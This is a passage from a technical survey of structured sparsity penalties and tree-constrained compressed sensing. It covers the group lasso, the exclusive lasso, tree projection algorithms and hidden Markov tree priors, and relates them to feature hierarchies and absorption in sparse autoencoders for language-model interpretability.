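They also report that Lounici, Pontil, Tsybakov and van de Geer independently obtained similar results for *multi-task learning*, where several related regressions use the same predictors and each group contains one predictor's coefficients across all the regressions. Such groups could make related inputs share dictionary atoms. Huang and Zhang's error bound for groups of equal size divides the logarithmic term per coefficient by the group size, so that term shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

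By these formulas, putting a parent and all its children in one group, the most obvious grouping for a hierarchy, is a poor choice when the children rarely occur together. Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 atoms in families of one parent and 20 children, and each input uses ten families, with the parent and one child active in each. Only 20 atoms are active, but their groups contain 210. Ignoring constants, the lasso needs about 134 measurements and the group lasso about 253.

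In *Theoretical Properties of the Overlapping Groups Lasso* (2011), Percival proves error bounds for the latent penalty under a generalised restricted eigenvalue condition. According to Obozinski and colleagues, the bounds scale as √B log M, where M is the number of groups and B is the size of the largest. In a tree with one ancestor group per atom, M is the number of atoms and B is the depth, so the tree raises the bounds only a little, while a long list of speculative groups would raise them more.

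### Why these theorems do not make a learned dictionary unique

All the theorems above assume that the dictionary and the groups are known, and give conditions under which the penalty finds the right code. In dictionary learning, the atoms are unknown too, and a second dictionary with different atoms may satisfy the same conditions, so meeting them doesn't show that the learned dictionary is the right one.

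The ordinary group lasso leaves more freedom than the parent–child exchange. If the atoms in a group are orthonormal, rotating them within their span and rotating the coefficients to match changes neither the reconstruction nor the group's L2 norm. So even when the data determine the group's subspace, the penalty does not determine the atoms within it.

This brings back the merged atom from the comma example. Suppose p and c share a group and we replace them with (p + c)/√2 and (p − c)/√2. The coefficients of a comma, p + c, change from (1, 1) to (√2, 0), and those of another punctuation mark, p, change from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). In both cases the group's norm is unchanged and no coefficient is negative. The L1 penalty is lower with a merged atom here, while the group lasso penalty is the same either way. The tree norm removes this tie by giving the child its own group, but the penalty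 is then lower with a partly absorbed atom.

### Unequal penalties in a sparse autoencoder

*Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization* (Li and Ren, 2025) applies group penalties to language-model activations. Its exponentially weighted group SAE (EWG-SAE) divides the atoms into five groups and halves the penalty from each group to the next, so the last group's penalty is a sixteenth of the first's. Li and Ren report less absorption, with reconstruction as good as that of the best existing methods.

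There is a plausible reason why this could work. A broad feature is active on many inputs, so it saves more than a narrow one by moving to a cheap group. Once the parent is cheaper than the child, there is less to gain from absorbing it. If the penalty within each group is an L1 sum, we can calculate the effect for the commas, with both strengths equal to 1. Let r be the parent's penalty rate divided by the child's. For a child atom along c + δp, the cost per comma is proportional to

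r(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²),

which is smallest at δ = r/√(1 − r²), or at full absorption, δ = 1, if that value is larger than 1. With the parent one group cheaper than the child, δ is 0.58. It is 0.26 with two groups between them and 0.06 with four. If both are in the same group, absorption is complete.

Unequal penalties can reduce absorption a lot, but only for parents and children that end up in different groups, and a deep hierarchy would soon run out of groups. The penalty also does not link particular atoms. It can penalize "punctuation mark" less than "comma", but it does not require "punctuation mark" to be active whenever "comma" is.

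Li and Ren take negative correlations between the groups as confirmation of a hierarchy. If these are correlations between activations, they are weak evidence for one. In a hierarchy, a parent is active whenever its child is, so their activations should be positively correlated. Absorption can make the correlation negative by switching the parent off where the child is active.

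## Penalties for siblings that exclude one another

A token is rarely both a comma and a question mark, so a prior for sibling atoms should penalize using both at once. The group lasso instead encourages selecting siblings together. With unit weights, its penalty for the coefficients (1, 1) is √2 when they share a group and 2 when they are in separate groups.

Zhou, Jin and Hoi (2010), in *Exclusive Lasso for Multi-task Feature Selection*, introduced a penalty for groups whose members compete. Their *exclusive lasso* adds up the absolute values within each group, squares the total, and sums over the groups:

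Ω(z) = Σ_g ‖z_g‖₁².

Now (1, 1) costs 4 in one group and 2 in separate groups. Expanding the square for a group of two shows where the difference comes from:

(|z₁| + |z₂|)² = z₁² + z₂² + 2|z₁||z₂|.

In the exclusive lasso, the product term penalizes using both siblings. The squared terms are a *ridge* penalty, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, and they cause the method's main problem.

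### The proximal step

For one group, the proximal operator of ½κ‖v‖₁² returns the v that minimises

½‖u − v‖² + ½κ‖v‖₁²,

where κ sets the penalty's strength. The solution applies a common threshold τ to every coefficient, as with L1, but here τ equals κ‖v‖₁ and so depends on the solution itself. To find it, sort the coefficients by absolute value. If the k largest stay active and their absolute values add up to S_k, then

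τ = κS_k / (1 + κk).

The value of k starts at 1 and increases as long as the next coefficient exceeds τ. For κ = 1 and u = (3, 1), the first threshold is 3/2. The second coefficient is smaller, so the result is (3/2, 0).

Campbell and Allen (2015), in *Within Group Variable Selection through the Exclusive Lasso*, believed that this step had no analytical solution, so they cycled through the coefficients instead. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Highly Efficient Algorithm for Solving Exclusive Lasso Problems*, give a routine that takes on the order of n log n operations for n coefficients and point out errors in two earlier derivations.

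| Input | L1, threshold 1.5 | Group lasso, threshold 1.5 | Exclusive lasso, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1.5, 0) | (1.58, 0.53) | (1.5, 0) |
| (3, 2) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.75, 1.17) | (1.33, 0.33) |
| (1, 0.2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| (0.1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.05, 0) |

The exclusive lasso's threshold rises with the overall strength of the family, so a weak atom can survive alone but not next to a strong sibling. Removing the weaker of two siblings still shrinks the stronger one as much as under L1, because the threshold has to reach the weaker coefficient u₂, which leaves the stronger one with at most u₁ − u₂. Two equally strong siblings both survive at any κ. For example, coefficients of (3, 3) each shrink to 3/(1 + 2κ). Campbell and Allen also warn that the method may leave more than one active variable in a group.

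### Families that are absent

The main problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that a lone coefficient u shrinks to u/2, or to u/(1 + κ) in general, but never reaches zero. In *Exclusive Group Lasso for Structured Variable Selection*, Gregoratti, Mestre and Buelga (2021) show that, for a whole dictionary, a group can be inactive only if each of its atoms has exactly zero correlation with the remaining error. With noise, this practically never happens.

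The nonnegative coefficients of an SAE help a little, because a family can then also stay off when all its atoms correlate negatively with the error. But if noise made each sign positive or negative with equal probability, a family of five children would stay off on only one in 32 of the inputs where it is absent. Most tokens are not punctuation marks, so the penalty would add weak activations of the comma and question mark features to their codes.

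This happens because the penalty approximates a rule that requires exactly one active variable in *every* group. Campbell and Allen cite a proof that no convex penalty approximates this rule more tightly. The rule suits their application, nuclear magnetic resonance, where each molecule in a sample has a known spectrum that may be slightly shifted. Their dictionary contains 33 molecules in 11 positions each, with one group per molecule, and every molecule is present in one position in their simulated samples.

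The rule also suits categories that cross. If every input describes a person, nationalities can form one group and professions another, and each group always has an active member. An identity from Gregoratti and colleagues covers the case of two nationalities and two professions. The square root of the exclusive penalty equals a latent group lasso penalty with one group for each of the four combinations. With four nationalities and five professions, the latent penalty needs 20 groups, while the exclusive lasso needs two.

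### Letting a family stay off

The simplest remedy is to add an L1 penalty of strength μ. The update then subtracts μ from each absolute value, stopping at zero, before applying the exclusive step. A lone coefficient u becomes (u − μ)/(1 + κ), or zero if u is at most μ. With μ = 0.5 and κ = 1, (0.1, 0) becomes (0, 0) and (3, 1) becomes (1.25, 0).

Adding a group or tree norm can also set the whole family of siblings to zero, and a tree norm links the children to their parent. But a single pass from the leaves to the root no longer gives the exact result, because the exclusive penalty shrinks coefficients by an amount that depends on their size, which the norm changes. For a lone coefficient of 3, with κ = 1 and a group threshold of 1, the correct result is 1, but applying the exclusive step and then the group step gives 0.5.

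One could instead drop the squares and penalise only the products |z₁||z₂|. A sibling active on its own would then incur no penalty, but the penalty would no longer be convex, and a solver could converge to a local minimum where the wrong sibling is active.

A hard rule avoids shrinkage by keeping the largest child and setting the others to zero, so (3, 1) becomes (3, 0). *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* uses such a rule in its hierarchical SAE (H-SAE). Each top-level atom has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 children, which runs only when the parent is active and keeps only the strongest child. The H-SAE had less absorption than a flat TopK SAE on the first-letter test, and its absorption grew more slowly with width. The two models differ in hierarchy, number of atoms and sibling rule, so the comparison does not show how much the sibling rule contributed.

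The rule can also be too strict. Some tokenisers merge a comma and a closing quotation mark into one token, so two sibling features apply to it. Under a hard rule, the dictionary needs a separate child atom for that combination, while a penalty allows both existing atoms to be active but increases the loss when they are.

### What the selection guarantees assume

Campbell and Allen prove that the exclusive lasso's predictions converge to the right values as the number of measurements grows. They assume bounded predictors, a linear model with Gaussian noise, and a bound on the penalty at the true coefficients. To prove that the coefficients also converge, they assume an invertible covariance matrix, as Bach does for the group lasso. Neither of Campbell and Allen's results guarantees that the exclusive lasso finds the right support, meaning the set of nonzero coefficients.

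Gregoratti and colleagues prove that, with n measurements, the method recovers the active atoms and their signs with probability at least 1 − exp(−n^η) for some η > 0, once n is large enough. Some of their assumptions resemble those for the lasso, such as active atoms that are far from linearly dependent and true coefficients within fixed bounds. They also assume that every group contains active atoms, that the number of active atoms stays comparable across groups, and that the number of groups grows more slowly than n. A dictionary in which most families are absent from any given input violates the assumption that every group contains active atoms.

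A version of the lasso's irrepresentable condition shows how little the grouping helps. When the penalty is weak, an inactive atom i in group g stays off if

|C_iJ C_JJ⁻¹ u| < ‖z_g‖₁.

As before, C contains the inner products between atoms and J is the set of active atoms. The vector u now has one entry for each active atom, equal to the L1 norm of its group times the sign of its coefficient. If all groups have the same L1 norm, that norm cancels and the condition reduces to the lasso's. If a group has no active atoms, the right-hand side is zero and the strict inequality cannot hold.

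The exclusive lasso can also switch on an inactive child in a weakly active family. Suppose "comma" is active with strength 3, a child from another family is active with strength 1, and their atoms are perpendicular. An inactive sibling of the weaker child has an atom with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the comma atom and 0 to the weaker child's atom. Under the lasso, the sibling stays off because 0.4 is below the threshold of 1. Under the exclusive lasso, the value to compare with 1 is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the sibling switches on.

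Campbell and Allen's simulations fit this picture. They used 100 observations and five groups of 20 predictors, with one true predictor in each group. The table gives the average number of true predictors found, out of five:

| Correlation parameter within / between groups | Lasso | Exclusive lasso | Lasso, then largest per group | Exclusive lasso, then largest per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 2.16 | 2.18 | 1.76 | 3.76 |
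| 0.9 / 0.6 | 3.70 | 3.86 | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 4.60 | 4.72 | 4.72 | 4.94 |

The exclusive lasso alone barely improves on the lasso, even though every group truly has one active member. The larger gains come from using a weaker penalty and then applying the hard rule of one active member per group. Gregoratti and colleagues also found no major gain over the lasso in their simulations, and concede that the structure is "rather weak and not much more constraining than plain sparsity".

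### What exclusivity adds to uniqueness

Exclusivity reduces the number of possible supports. A family of 20 children has 1,048,576 possible sets of active children, but only 21 if at most one can be active. This makes the code easier to find when the dictionary is known.

It does not help to determine a child's direction, because the parent–child exchange remains possible whether or not siblings may occur together. The competition term cannot choose between the resulting dictionaries, because all its products are zero when only one child is active. The squares do choose, but wrongly. For a parent of strength s and a perpendicular child of strength 1, with the parent in a group of its own, the penalty is

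(s − m)² + 1 + m²

when the child's atom points along a_c + m a_p. It is lowest at m = s/2, the same partial absorption as under the latent group lasso.

Exclusivity can even make the parent redundant. Suppose exactly one child is active whenever the parent is, and all strengths are 1. The parent's coefficient then equals the sum of its children's coefficients, so

z_p a_p + Σᵢ zᵢ aᵢ = Σᵢ zᵢ (a_p + aᵢ).

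The merged atoms on the right reproduce the data without a parent atom. The same holds if the parent's strength is any fixed multiple of each child's.

In this case the data no longer determine the parent's direction, whereas the ordinary exchange leaves it fixed. Every comma has the same vector p + c, and every question mark has the same vector p + q. Any vector v can therefore serve as the parent if the children are p + c − v and p + q − v. A tree constraint does not help, because it requires an active parent atom but does not restrict that atom's direction.

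If p, c and q are perpendicular and equally long, the parent p lies outside the plane that the data span. The closest direction in that plane is the mean of p + c and p + q, which has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with p. With 20 perpendicular children, the similarity rises to 0.98. The family mean is therefore a good estimate of the parent's direction in large families, but only if the children are perpendicular, which these data cannot confirm. *HiPACE* tries both the family mean and the first principal component as the parent's direction, and finds that the mean works in a model's middle layers and the principal component in a deep one.

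The H-SAE has this problem because it keeps one child for every active parent. To make the parents meaningful, its loss includes the error from reconstructing the input with the parents alone, weighted by 0.1. In the example, this term would select the family mean if commas and question marks were equally common. If 90% of the marks were commas, it would select a direction with a cosine of 0.999 to p + c and only 0.73 to p, so the "punctuation" atom would in effect be a comma atom.

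Inputs with the parent alone remove the redundancy. So do strengths that vary separately, which Theorem 3 of Peng and colleagues assumes alongside exactly one active child. A third way is for siblings to occur together occasionally, because

(p + c) + (p + q) − (p + c + q) = p.

The rare inputs in which sibling features occur together can reveal the parent's direction. A hard exclusivity rule would lose that information by giving these inputs their own child atom.

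### Competition in recent sparse autoencoders

In several recent SAEs, groups of atoms compete, but siblings within a group do not. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, a gate selects one group of atoms, and the atoms within it can be active together. The Switch SAE sends each input to one of several "experts", each with its own atoms. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) reports that these experts learn many of the same features, and proposes activating two or more experts per input instead. The duplication resembles the repeated "doctor" atoms in a forced tree, and perhaps has a similar cause, since the Switch SAE cannot combine atoms from two experts for the same input.

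Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, use the exclusive lasso, but in their SAE the regions of an image compete for each atom. They divide an image into regions of similar, neighbouring patches and record which patches activate the atom. For each region they take the square root of the number of active patches, then add up these values and square the total. For nine active patches, the penalty is 9 if they all lie in one region and 27 if they are spread evenly over three. Because the penalty depends only on whether the atom is active, and not how strongly, it does not directly penalize the size of the coefficients.

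This penalty and an accompanying group penalty raised the average overlap between atoms and regions from 0.516 to 0.594 on a layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. The test regions come from the same clustering method as the training regions, so some improvement was to be expected. A separate score for how consistently each atom responds to one concept rose by 2.37% on average.

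Artificial data would allow a more direct test of sibling penalties. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates hierarchies in which at most one child of a parent is active, and adjusts the firing rates to compensate because exclusion makes each child fire less often. For example, if two children each fire with probability 0.5 and one is dropped whenever both fire, their average rate falls to 0.375. The adjustment assumes that siblings would otherwise fire independently, so correlated features can miss their target rates. Parents in this data can also be active without any child, so a penalty that recovers these parents might still fail when a parent is active only alongside one of its children.

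## Hard tree constraints and the number of measurements they save

Penalties discourage unwanted supports, but they usually shrink the coefficients too. A hard tree constraint instead forbids every support that breaks the tree, without shrinking the coefficients. This makes the coding problem, which was convex with the tree norm, nonconvex. But one can count the supports that remain, and their number determines how many coordinates a signal needs for its code to be recoverable.

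### Recovering a code from few measurements

*Compressed sensing* recovers a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than the vector has entries. Let z have N coefficients, K of them nonzero. Each of the M measurements is a weighted sum of these coefficients, so together they form a vector x = Dz, where D is an M × N matrix. As in the regression theorems for group penalties, the columns of D correspond to atoms and the measurements to the signal's coordinates, but in compressed sensing an engineer can choose D, usually at random.

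Without noise, 2K measurements can be enough to single out the right code, but finding it means searching through the supports, and a little noise can change the answer completely. Practical methods rely on the *restricted isometry property*. D has this property with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most K nonzero coefficients. If it also holds for 2K coefficients, D nearly preserves the distance between any two K-sparse codes, so a small error in x cannot turn one into a very different one. Checking the property for a given matrix is intractable in general. A matrix with random Gaussian entries has it with high probability once M is of order K log(N/K), and Hegde, Indyk and Schmidt (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Structured Sparsity*, note that this order is the best possible for arbitrary sparse codes.

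The improvement in Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, is to require the inequality only for codes with permitted supports. They use a theorem by Blumensath and Davies, which says that if there are S permitted supports of K atoms each, a random matrix has the weaker property with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ once

M ≥ (2/cδ²) · (ln 2S + K ln(12/δ) + t),

where c is a positive constant. The term K ln(12/δ) is the price of controlling all the codes on one support, which fill a K-dimensional space. The term ln 2S comes from adding up the failure probabilities of all S supports. Each of these probabilities falls exponentially with M, so multiplying the number of supports by ten adds only a fixed number of measurements.

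### Counting the supports

A complete binary tree with ten levels has 1,023 atoms. If ten atoms are active and there is no tree rule, there are about 3.3 × 10²³ possible supports, and specifying one takes about 78 bits. The tree rule requires the support to be a rooted subtree of ten nodes. There are (20 choose 10)/11 = 16,796 such subtrees, a Catalan number, so specifying one takes about 14 bits.

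Hegde and colleagues explain why the tree's size hardly matters. A rooted subtree with K active nodes can always be described in 2K bits, using two bits per node to record whether its left and right children are active. Without a tree, each active atom needs an address, which gets longer as the dictionary grows. Adding an eleventh level to the example raises the unrestricted count from 78 to 88 bits but leaves the tree's count at 14.

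For a binary tree, ln S in the theorem is therefore at most K ln 4, compared with roughly K ln(eN/K) without the tree constraint. The other terms don't depend on N, so the required number of measurements grows like K instead of K log(N/K).

At a fixed size, with δ = 0.1 and t left out, the tree reduces the number of bits by 82% but the theorem's bound by only 43%. The bracket in the theorem is about 58 with the tree and 103 without it. The bound falls less than the bits because both figures include 48 for the ten coefficients themselves. The factor in front of the bracket, 200/c, is large, so the theorem is useful for comparing rates of growth but not for setting M.

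### Model-based CoSaMP

CoSaMP is a greedy algorithm that guesses a support, fits the coefficients and then corrects the guess. Baraniuk and colleagues replace its two "keep the largest coefficients" steps with "keep the best tree". Starting from z = 0 and a remaining error r = x, each round does the following:

1. Compute Dᵀr, the correlation of every atom with the remaining error.
2. Approximate these correlations as well as possible by a sum of two K-atom tree-shaped codes, and take the support of that sum.
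3. Merge this support with that of the current code, which gives at most 3K atoms.
4. Fit x by least squares using only the merged atoms.
5. Keep the rooted subtree of K atoms with the largest sum of squared coefficients, and set the rest to zero.
6. Subtract the new reconstruction from x to get the new r.

The guarantee requires δ ≤ 0.1 for all sums of four permitted codes. After i rounds, the error in z is then at most 2⁻ⁱ‖z‖ + 15‖n‖, where n is the noise in the measurements. The condition covers sums of four because the proof compares the support from step 2 with the support of the current error, and each can combine two trees. The union of four rooted subtrees is itself a rooted subtree with at most 4K atoms, so the number of measurements is still of order K.

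The main experiment used 1,024-sample signals made of five cubic pieces with jumps at random places. Across 500 trials per setting, the tree version recovered the wavelet coefficients almost perfectly from 3K measurements, while ordinary CoSaMP needed 5K. In another test, CoSaMP needed about K more measurements each time the signal length doubled, while the tree version needed no more. In preparatory runs for a test with noise, near-perfect recovery required 3.5K measurements with the tree version, 4.5K with L1 minimisation and 5K with CoSaMP, so the tree version saved fewer measurements over L1 minimisation than over CoSaMP.

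For the comparisons at a fixed length, Baraniuk and colleagues had replaced each signal with its best tree-shaped approximation, so the data satisfied the tree constraint exactly. Their "HeaviSine" test signal satisfies it only roughly. From 80 measurements and with K = 26, the tree version reached a normalised error of 0.037, compared with 0.036 for the best approximation by a tree of that size, computed from the whole signal. The tree constraint also cut the error of iterative hard thresholding, a simpler algorithm that alternates gradient steps with pruning, from 0.627 to 0.080 on this signal.

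### Finding the best tree

Steps 2 and 5 need a *tree projection*, which finds the rooted subtree of a given size with the largest sum of squared coefficients. Simply keeping the largest coefficients may not produce a tree. Suppose the root A has value 3, its children B and C have values 1 and 2, and B has a single child D with value 5. The two largest values are those of D and A, but a rooted subtree that contains D must also contain B.

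An exact method is dynamic programming. Let W(i, t) be the largest sum of squares in a subtree of t atoms rooted at i. For a binary tree,

W(i, t) = zᵢ² + max over r of [W(left, r) + W(right, t − 1 − r)].

One fills in the table from the leaves to the root, then follows the best choices back down. In the example, W(B, 2) = 26 and W(C, 1) = 4, so the best tree of three atoms is A, B and D, with a sum of 35, and the best tree of two is A and C, with a sum of 13. Cartis and Thompson (2013), in *An exact tree projection algorithm for wavelets*, prove that this takes on the order of NK operations. This is fewer than the NK² one would expect from trying every split for every atom and size, because most atoms are near the leaves and have few descendants to divide up.

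They did this because the recovery guarantees assume an exact projection, which the usual fast methods do not provide. One such method grows the tree greedily from the root. With a budget of three, it picks A, C and B and never reaches D. Another, the condensing sort and select algorithm, solves a relaxed problem that allows fractions of atoms. With a budget of two, it selects A and half each of B and D, which makes a tree of three atoms. A method by Donoho applies a fixed penalty for each atom. In the example, it returns one atom if the penalty is above 13, three if it is between 4 and 13, and four if it is below 4, so no penalty gives two. Baraniuk and colleagues used the condensing algorithm in their experiments. It worked well, but strictly speaking their guarantee does not cover it.

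When K is a fixed fraction of N, as it often is for images, the exact method takes time quadratic in N. A cheaper approximation must meet two different requirements. A *tail* approximation leaves out at most a constant times the energy (sum of squares) that the best tree leaves out. This is not enough for step 2. Suppose the correlations have a total energy of 100 and the best tree captures 10. Selecting nothing leaves out 100 instead of 90, which is only 11% worse, yet the algorithm makes no progress. A *head* approximation excludes this by capturing at least a fixed fraction of what the best tree captures. With both, one can repeat

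z ← T(z + H(Dᵀ(x − Dz))),

where H is the head approximation and T the tail approximation.

*Nearly Linear-Time Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Hegde, Indyk and Schmidt, 2014) gives both a tail and a head algorithm. The tail algorithm uses Donoho's penalty per atom and traces how the best tree changes as the penalty decreases. The head algorithm finds small subtrees by dynamic programming and repeatedly adds the most valuable one, together with its path to the root. Both may return trees with more than K atoms. *Better Approximations for Tree Sparsity in Nearly-Linear Time* (Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt, 2017) removes this drawback and gets within any chosen factor 1 ± ε of the optimum.

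| Method, for a binary tree | Order of operations | Largest tree returned | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Cartis and Thompson) | NK | K | optimal |
| Tail (Hegde and colleagues) | N log N | 2K | at most twice the smallest squared error |
| Head (Hegde and colleagues) | N log N + K log² N | 6K | at least a quarter of the largest energy |
| Either (Backurs and colleagues) | N times powers of log N and 1/ε | K | within 1 ± ε |

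The last row is mainly of theoretical interest, since the bound for the tail version contains log⁹ N, which is about 2 × 10¹¹ for an image of 512 by 512 pixels. *Improved Algorithms For Structured Sparse Recovery* (2017) later proved that linear time is enough for constant-factor approximations that also keep to K atoms. A much faster exact method is unlikely soon, because Backurs and colleagues show that it would also speed up (min, +) convolution, for which nobody has found a substantially faster algorithm despite much study.

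In a timing test on an image of that size with about 35,000 active coefficients, the exact projection took 4.4 seconds and a tail approximation took 0.011 seconds. Hegde and colleagues also report recovering such an image, with some 10,000 active coefficients, from about 35,000 measurements. The signal-to-noise ratio was 101.4 decibels with exact projections and 99.2 with approximate ones, compared with 22.7 for L1 minimisation and 12.5 for CoSaMP. The approximate version used the tail algorithm for both steps. In theory this can fail, which is why a head approximation is required, but it did not fail in this test.

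For sparse autoencoders, the exact method would usually be fast enough. K is typically in the tens and smaller than M, so NK operations are fewer than the MN needed to multiply by the dictionary once. But the bound in *Model-based Sketching and Recovery with Expanders* (2014) also contains the square of the number of children per atom, which could make the method slower for wide trees.

### When the signal breaks the rule

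The constraint allows a parent to have a coefficient of zero, because an atom in a permitted support may have any coefficient, but the parent still uses up one of the K places. If the only active atom is on the tenth level, the support must also include its nine ancestors, so with K = 5 the algorithm cannot represent that input however many measurements it has.

As with the count behind the tree norm, absorbing the parent saves nothing under the constraint, but the constraint does not forbid it either.

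Small violations of the tree constraint do limited harm. If the true code is a tree with slightly more than K atoms, Baraniuk and colleagues bound the additional error by a constant times the part that does not fit. If the code has no tree structure at all, their guarantee again requires K log(N/K) measurements. These make the recovery stable, but the error is still only guaranteed to be comparable to that of the best tree-shaped approximation, because the constraint excludes the true code.

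Real signals often have many small coefficients instead of exact zeros. For codes whose tree approximations improve steadily as K grows, Baraniuk and colleagues show that on the order of K measurements are still enough, provided that D does not amplify the parts left out too much and that the best small tree always lies inside the best larger one. Exact projections can violate this nesting assumption. In the example above, the best tree of two atoms contains C and the best tree of three does not, so the theorem as stated does not cover all trees.

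### More atoms in the same dimension

A network's width fixes M, so a weaker isometry condition means that more atoms can fit into the same space. How many more depends on the shape of the tree. The result that M need not grow with N assumes that each atom has few children, as in wavelets, whereas hierarchies of concepts can be shallow and wide. For about 16,000 atoms with 20 active, the counts are:

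| Permitted supports | Bits per support | Reduction in the theorem's bound (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any 20 atoms | 218 | – |
| Families of one parent and 20 children, tree rule only | 139 | 22% |
| The same families, ten active with exactly one child each | 117 | 28% |
| Binary tree | at most 33 | 52% |

With families, the code still has to specify which of the 762 parents are active, so the logarithm of the dictionary's size comes back.

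Isometry is also a stricter requirement than uniqueness. In the earlier example of one parent and nine children in three dimensions, the tree rule could make the codes unique. But if the children's atoms lie in the plane perpendicular to the parent, at least two of them are within 20 degrees of each other, and a little noise can make one look like the other. If δ must be at most 0.1 for pairs of siblings, only two children fit in that plane.

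These bounds apply to random atoms, which training does not produce. They also concern what a solver can recover, which may be more than the network itself can read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves a gap between ordinary compressed sensing and a version in which the next layer must read each feature linearly. Even under this stricter requirement, one layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons if few features are active at once. Storing many features therefore does not require a tree.

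The results so far assume that the atoms and the tree are known. Peng and colleagues also use compressed sensing to argue that sparse features can be recovered from activations, and they treat the uniqueness of the dictionary as a separate question. A tree makes uniqueness harder to establish because it allows fewer supports, which leaves fewer intersections between supports from which to identify an atom.

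The isometry condition can resolve the parent–child exchange only if the true parent and child directions are nearly perpendicular. If a parent and child have atoms of length one with cosine similarity ρ, then δ is at least |ρ|. For perpendicular p and c, requiring δ ≤ 0.1 therefore keeps t between about −0.1 and 0.1, which almost fixes the child's direction. But if the network's own directions for "punctuation mark" and "comma" had a cosine similarity of 0.3, the true dictionary would violate this requirement, and one in which an exchange had made them perpendicular would satisfy it.

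## Probability models for tree-shaped sparsity

A probability model can make a child feature unlikely to be active without its parent rather than forbid it, so the child can still be active alone if the evidence is strong. The model also needs a distribution for the strengths of active features. When the atoms are learned, this distribution affects the direction of a child's atom more than the tree does.

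### The hidden Markov tree

The best-known model comes from Crouse, Nowak and Baraniuk, in *Wavelet-based statistical signal processing using hidden Markov models* (1998). Each wavelet coefficient has a hidden state, on or off. The coefficient is Gaussian with mean zero, with a large variance in the on state and a small variance in the off state, so an off coefficient is usually small but not exactly zero. Each state depends on its parent's state through *transition probabilities*, which make a child more likely to be on when its parent is on.

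The fitting algorithm alternates between computing the probability of each state and re-estimating the parameters from those probabilities. It computes them in two passes. Let f_j(x_u) be the density of node u's coefficient in state j, and p_jk the probability that a child is in state k when its parent is in state j. The upward pass goes from the leaves to the root and computes

β_u(j) = f_j(x_u) · Π_v Σ_k p_jk β_v(k),

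where v runs over the children of u. This is the density of all the coefficients in u's subtree if u is in state j. The downward pass then goes from the root to the leaves and adds the evidence from the rest of the tree.

Suppose a parent is on with probability 0.1, and its child is on with probability 0.4 if the parent is on and 0.01 if it is off. The child's coefficient is 20 times as likely in the on state as in the off state, while the parent's coefficient is equally likely in both. The upward pass gives 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 = 8.6 for the parent being on and 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 = 1.19 for it being off, which raises the parent's probability of being on from 0.10 to 0.45. The child's probability is 0.51. If the parent's coefficient is also 20 times as likely in the on state, the downward pass raises the child's probability to 0.89.

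Computing time grows in proportion to the number of nodes. In large trees, products of small probabilities can become too small for a computer to represent. Durand, Goncalvès and Guédon (2004), in *Computational Methods for Hidden Markov Tree Models*, avoid this by computing conditional probabilities throughout, which takes about 50% more computation.

The fit reaches only a local maximum of the likelihood. With only one signal, similar coefficients must also share parameters. *Signal Estimation Using Wavelet-Markov Models*, an earlier paper by Crouse, Baraniuk and Nowak, reports a denoising error of 1.9, compared with 6.3 for a standard thresholding method. That experiment left out the links between states, so the result supports their noise model but not the tree.

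### Spike-and-slab trees

Wavelet coefficients can be computed directly from a signal, but with overlapping atoms or compressed measurements, the coefficients are unknown too. In 2009, He and Carin adapted the tree to compressed sensing with a *spike-and-slab* prior, under which a coefficient is either exactly zero (the spike) or drawn from a broad Gaussian (the slab). The probability that a coefficient is drawn from the slab depends on whether its parent coefficient is zero.

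They fit the model by Gibbs sampling, which redraws each unknown in turn from its distribution given all the others and then averages over many rounds. Let u be the correlation of a unit-length atom with whatever the other atoms leave unexplained. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the slab has standard deviation τ and the atom has no children, the log-odds that it is on are

ln(q/(1 − q)) − ½ ln(1 + τ²/σ²) + τ²u² / (2σ²(σ² + τ²)),

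where q is its probability of being on given the parent's state. The first term is the tree's contribution. For q = 0.4 it is −0.41, and for q = 0.01 it is −4.60, so switching on a child costs 4.19 more when the parent is off. With σ = 1, τ = 3 and u = 2.5, the child switches on 78% of the time if its parent is on and 5% of the time if it is off.

The same probabilities determine how much each child changes the parent's log-odds of being active. An active child adds ln(0.4/0.01) = 3.69, and an inactive child subtracts ln(0.99/0.6) = 0.50, so eight inactive children outweigh one active child. If a parent has 20 children and usually only one is active, 0.4 is much too high a probability for each child to be active when the parent is. With 0.05 instead, one active child outweighs 19 inactive ones.

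*Multiscale Shrinkage and Lévy Processes* (2014) compares He and Carin's model with a new tree prior that makes most coefficients small but none exactly zero. The new prior gave the best estimate of the noise variance and produced better images. He and Carin's model overestimated the noise, while a shrinkage model without a tree underestimated it, apparently because it treated some noise as signal. Although the new prior's proponents ran the comparison, it suggests that a tree prior does not need exact zeros to be useful for images.

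Other variants keep the tree but replace the sampler. He, Chen and Carin (2010), in *Tree-Structured compressive sensing with variational bayesian analysis*, approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution and also apply the model to the cosine transform used in JPEG. *Graphical Models Concepts in Compressed Sensing* (2010) describes a method that combines exact inference on the tree with approximate message passing for the measurements. *A Max-Product EM Algorithm for Reconstructing Markov-tree Sparse Signals from Compressive Samples* searches for the most probable states instead of averaging over them.

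### Soft and hard rules

With the probabilities from the example, a soft and a hard rule assign these costs (negative natural logarithms of the probabilities) to a parent and one child:

| Parent | Child | Soft rule (0.4 and 0.01) | Hard rule (0.4 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| on | off | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| on | on | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| off | on | 4.71 | infinite |

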